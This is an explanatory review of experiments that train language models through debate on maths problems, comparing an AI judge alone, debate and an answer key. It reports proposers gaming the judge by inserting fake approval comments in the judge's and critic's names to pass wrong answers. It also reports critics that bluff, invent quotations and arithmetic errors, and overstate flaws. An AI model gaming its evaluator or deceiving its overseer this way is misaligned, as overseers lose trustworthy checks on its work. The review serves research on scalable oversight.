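Yue and Vance also trained a model without the judge, rewarding it for giving the answer that appeared in most of its samples from before training. This worked as well as rewarding it for matching the answer key. If the same is true in mathematics, some of the proposer's improvement may come from knowledge it already had. Neither team reports a run with that reward, which would be a useful comparison.

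### Harder problems and shorter critiques

Kenton and colleagues ran a similar experiment with more capable models, and their judge remained much more reliable. After supervised training, the policy was about as capable as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and were split evenly between training and validation. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

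Kenton and colleagues see the choice of problems as an important difference from the earlier experiment. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise correct solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, the players could reason privately at length, but the critic's visible text was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

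The proposer's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic received the rest. The table gives peak accuracy on the validation problems, with the lower end of the 95% interval.

| Reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key (roofline) | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

With another decimal place, the share of the gap recovered is

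(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

Training on the judge alone, without a critic, produced most of the improvement, raising accuracy from a little under 67% to 72.6%. Debate added about two points.

The 45% is also very uncertain. Debate would have recovered 66% of the gap if the true roofline were at the lower end of its interval, or 23% if debate's own accuracy were at the lower end of its interval. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent. If the answers carried a quarter of the assumed information, the probability would be about 93%.

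#### Stability after the peak

Comparing peak accuracy favours the judge-alone runs, because their accuracy later declined and a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. In debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for many steps, and the judge's correlation with the truth held steady for much longer. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the extra two points.

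Slower learning may explain part of the difference. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and gave the proposer about half of each batch, so by a crude estimate each step moved the proposer an eighth as far as a judge-alone step. Slower learning alone doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, though a lower learning rate can sometimes produce one. The paper reports no judge-alone run at the lower rate.

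### What the proposer learned without a critic

In the judge-alone runs, the proposer learned to approve its own solutions by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob, the critic's name in the prompts. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

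In one problem, a boss adds nine letters in order to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types them from the top. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Any of the first seven letters could still be in the pile, and letter 9 might have been typed before lunch or might arrive after some of the others have been typed. If k of the first seven remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The proposer counted only the 2⁷ = 128 possible sets because it assumed that letter 9 always came next. Its solution then included remarks in the names of Bob and the judge calling the logic clean and the answer correct, and the real judge accepted 128.

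Although the judge's weights were fixed, its behaviour changed because the solutions it read had changed. Its responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became superficial. The prompt may have suggested the impersonation, since it tells the proposer to expect both a judge and an opponent called Bob. A different prompt might have led to a different trick, though probably not to honest solutions. In a post about the results, Kenton and colleagues write that a model trained directly on an AI judge's rewards learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried.

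These tricks may also spread to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the answer key supplied the reward, the model scored much better on training problems than on new ones, and this gap was smaller when the judge supplied it. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened the gap a lot for the answer key but only a little for the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge may work on almost any question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the model could learn a trick from a few problems where it succeeds and then use it everywhere.

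### What the critic learned

With a critic present, the proposer did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Some of the critiques worked as debate is meant to. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest possible product of two sums, E and F, which add up to 8. The proposer derived a lower limit of about 3.62 for E, assumed that E could reach it, and got a product of about 15.86. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that the equation has only one real solution at that limit, although the problem requires three. The judge confirmed this and rejected the answer, which was less than 1% below the true minimum of about 15.97.

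Other critiques were bluffs. When the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms, the critic accused it of mishandling a special case that the proposer had checked. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the accusation. The critic also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. These quibbles sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

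Kenton and colleagues tried prompting the critic either to confirm correct solutions or to give the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both prompts because the reward favoured attacking solutions.

Kenton and colleagues do not regard dishonest critiques as a failure in themselves. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether the client is innocent or guilty. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate. On this view, a critic that overstates its case makes the test harder, so the proposer has to write solutions that survive it. But they admit that the critiques fell short of the ideal, with bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge rule against a "catastrophic" flaw.

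Discarding the critic is less reassuring when the same network is both proposer and critic. Kenton and colleagues want to prevent reward hacking partly because a model that earns reward by cheating may develop a general tendency to cheat. By the same reasoning, rewarding the critic for false accusations could affect the proposer, because the two share weights. The experiment measured whether answers were right and how well the judge classified them, so we can't tell from its results whether this happened.

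### Changing the game until it worked

The successful runs came after Kenton and colleagues changed the rules. Without word limits, the critic had won almost every debate by being verbose and, according to their post, accuracy had collapsed. They now think debate training will probably lead to a hacked judge unless the rules restrict the players.

 They now think that debate training will probably lead to a hacked judge by default, unless the rules restrict the players.

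This history is also evidence about debate, since adding a critic was not enough and the positive result applies to a game with short critiques. The word limit did not need precise tuning. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar peaks, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. The critic that misled the judge in the experiment by Wells and colleagues could write up to 768 tokens, or very roughly 570 words. That is consistent with length mattering, but their judge was also a different and probably weaker model.

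A developer could notice part of this problem without an answer key, because the rewards would show a critic winning nearly every debate. Checking the repair is harder, because the verdicts may be wrong even if each side wins about half the time. In the mathematics experiment, the answer key showed that the verdicts were still informative. On a task without an answer key, the developer would have to assume that a limit chosen on mathematics also works there.

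#### What a word limit costs

Some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Because the judge rules only on the final answer, the critic may also need to show that a flaw changes the result. Kenton and colleagues worry that the limits exclude substantive critiques and let subtle flaws through. Training could even favour such flaws, because a wrong solution gets a higher reward if the critic can't refute it briefly.

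The limit also addresses only one of the judge's weaknesses. False quotations and emphatic language can still sway the judge, and a judge with different weaknesses would need different rules.

#### Repairs that failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways to make the judge harder to fool without a critic. In the first, the judge chose between two solutions. The proposer learned to exploit this judge faster than the ordinary one, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the second, the proposer had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics. A preliminary version of debate that allowed draws did no better than the judge alone.

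Another possible fix is to use a panel of judges, since different judges may not all share the same weakness. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested panels of three to seven AI judges, with both voting and discussion, and found no significant gain in accuracy. The debaters were not trained against the panel, so the test does not show whether a panel would be harder to exploit.

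### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words to see what happens when it can hardly solve the problems alone. They then compared the judge alone, a two-turn debate, and a three-turn debate in which the proposer answers the critique.

The judge's verdicts stayed reliable longest in three-turn debate, which adds a rebuttal, and became unreliable soonest without a critic. Accuracy was also highest in three-turn debate and lowest without a critic. Three-turn debate with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as two-turn debate with the standard judge. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal had brought no advantage, presumably because that judge's verdicts were already reliable.

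This is encouraging for cases where the supervisor is much weaker than the model it oversees. But slower learning could again be part of the explanation, because the first solution gets about half of the training in a two-turn debate and about a third in a three-turn one.

The debates themselves were less encouraging. With the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and in two-turn debates the critic easily swayed the judge. In three-turn debates, the proposer responded with capital letters and accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In one debate, the critic identified no error and only urged the judge to examine a derivative closely. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the right answer.

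### Players with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also prompted the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. At first it often did, though not very skilfully. On one problem it showed that its method failed in every case it had tried, then gave 1,024 as the answer anyway. In another solution it wrote that it was supposed to be wrong.

Training overrode the instruction. Accuracy started much lower than with the normal prompt but rose to about the same peak, and late in training the solutions looked like ordinary attempts to solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake.

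The recovery also happened without a critic, so it is mostly evidence about the effect of rewards from a reasonably informative judge. Debate's advantage appeared later, when the runs without a critic began to exploit the judge. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer learned to ignore the prompt over about the first 20% of training, then learned to hack the judge.

The outcome was different when the critic's prompt told it to mislead by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in right ones. Only defending wrong solutions conflicts with the critic's reward, because it gains whenever the judge rejects a solution. After training against the weakened judge, the critic still invented arithmetic errors, and the judge still accepted them. The verdicts were worse than in debates with ordinary prompts, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same. Wells and colleagues had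 seen the same pattern.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A prompt is easier to override than an aim a model acquired in training, and a model with such an aim might avoid exploring the behaviour that training would reinforce.

### Where learning stopped

Kenton and colleagues ran matches between proposers and critics from different points in training. Later proposers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, while later critics improved against a fixed proposer for roughly the first 25%. Neither showed consistent progress after those points, and accuracy on the validation problems levelled off at about the same time.

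They saw no clear sign of players cycling through strategies. But the opponents came from points only 5% of training apart, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

It is unclear why accuracy stopped short of the roofline. One possible obstacle appeared in the separate runs that trained the critic on true labels, where the critic learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have tended to stick to its initial verdict. Either way, making the critic better at spotting errors will not help much unless the judge can use its critiques. In ordinary debate, the critic also has no incentive to convey that a solution is right.

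### Does the critic have to learn?

Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic together with the proposer is essential. They base this on preliminary runs, reported without figures, in which frozen critics did about as well as the judge alone or worse. By contrast, when Arcadia Alignment selected among sampled outputs instead of training, an untrained critic usually helped and optimising it brought no measurable gain.

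The amount of optimisation could explain both results. During training, a proposer faces the same frozen critic thousands of times and can learn what the critic overlooks. Best-of-10 selection can make a trick at most ten times as common, whereas training without a critic led the proposer to impersonate the judge almost every time. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer starts exploiting the ordinary one.

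The tasks and models differed too. On some of the sampled tasks, an ordinary critic and rebuttal had brought the proposer close to its ceiling, which left little room for a better critic to help. The critic there was also Claude Sonnet 4.6, a capable model paired with a much smaller judge. Training would improve a weaker starting critic more.

The null result is hard to interpret because the samples were small. If the effect of optimising the critic varied between problems with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, its average over the ten programming problems would have a standard error of nearly five points. In the training runs, the benefit of debate over the judge alone peaked at 2.1 points, so a gain of that size would have been too small to detect. The preliminary runs with frozen critics are also hard to assess because the paper does not say how many there were or whether the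 critics had the same word limits.

Training a critic can also do harm. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to make spurious attacks, and training without word limits ruined the game that Kenton and colleagues had designed. Guan and Hou trained both players in their prover-estimator runs and report that the players fell into degenerate strategies. Researchers who train a critic therefore need rules that keep it from overpowering the judge.

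In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* listed three experiments that train models by debate: the two on mathematics and the reading-comprehension runs by Arnesen and colleagues. None of them fully compares trained critics with untrained ones. The most plausible way to reconcile the results is that an untrained critic helps at first but becomes inadequate as the proposer adapts to it. If so, accuracy with a frozen critic should rise initially, as it does in debate, and fall later, as it does with the judge alone. If it stayed level instead, most of the benefit would come from simply having a critic, and developers could avoid the difficulties of training two players at once.
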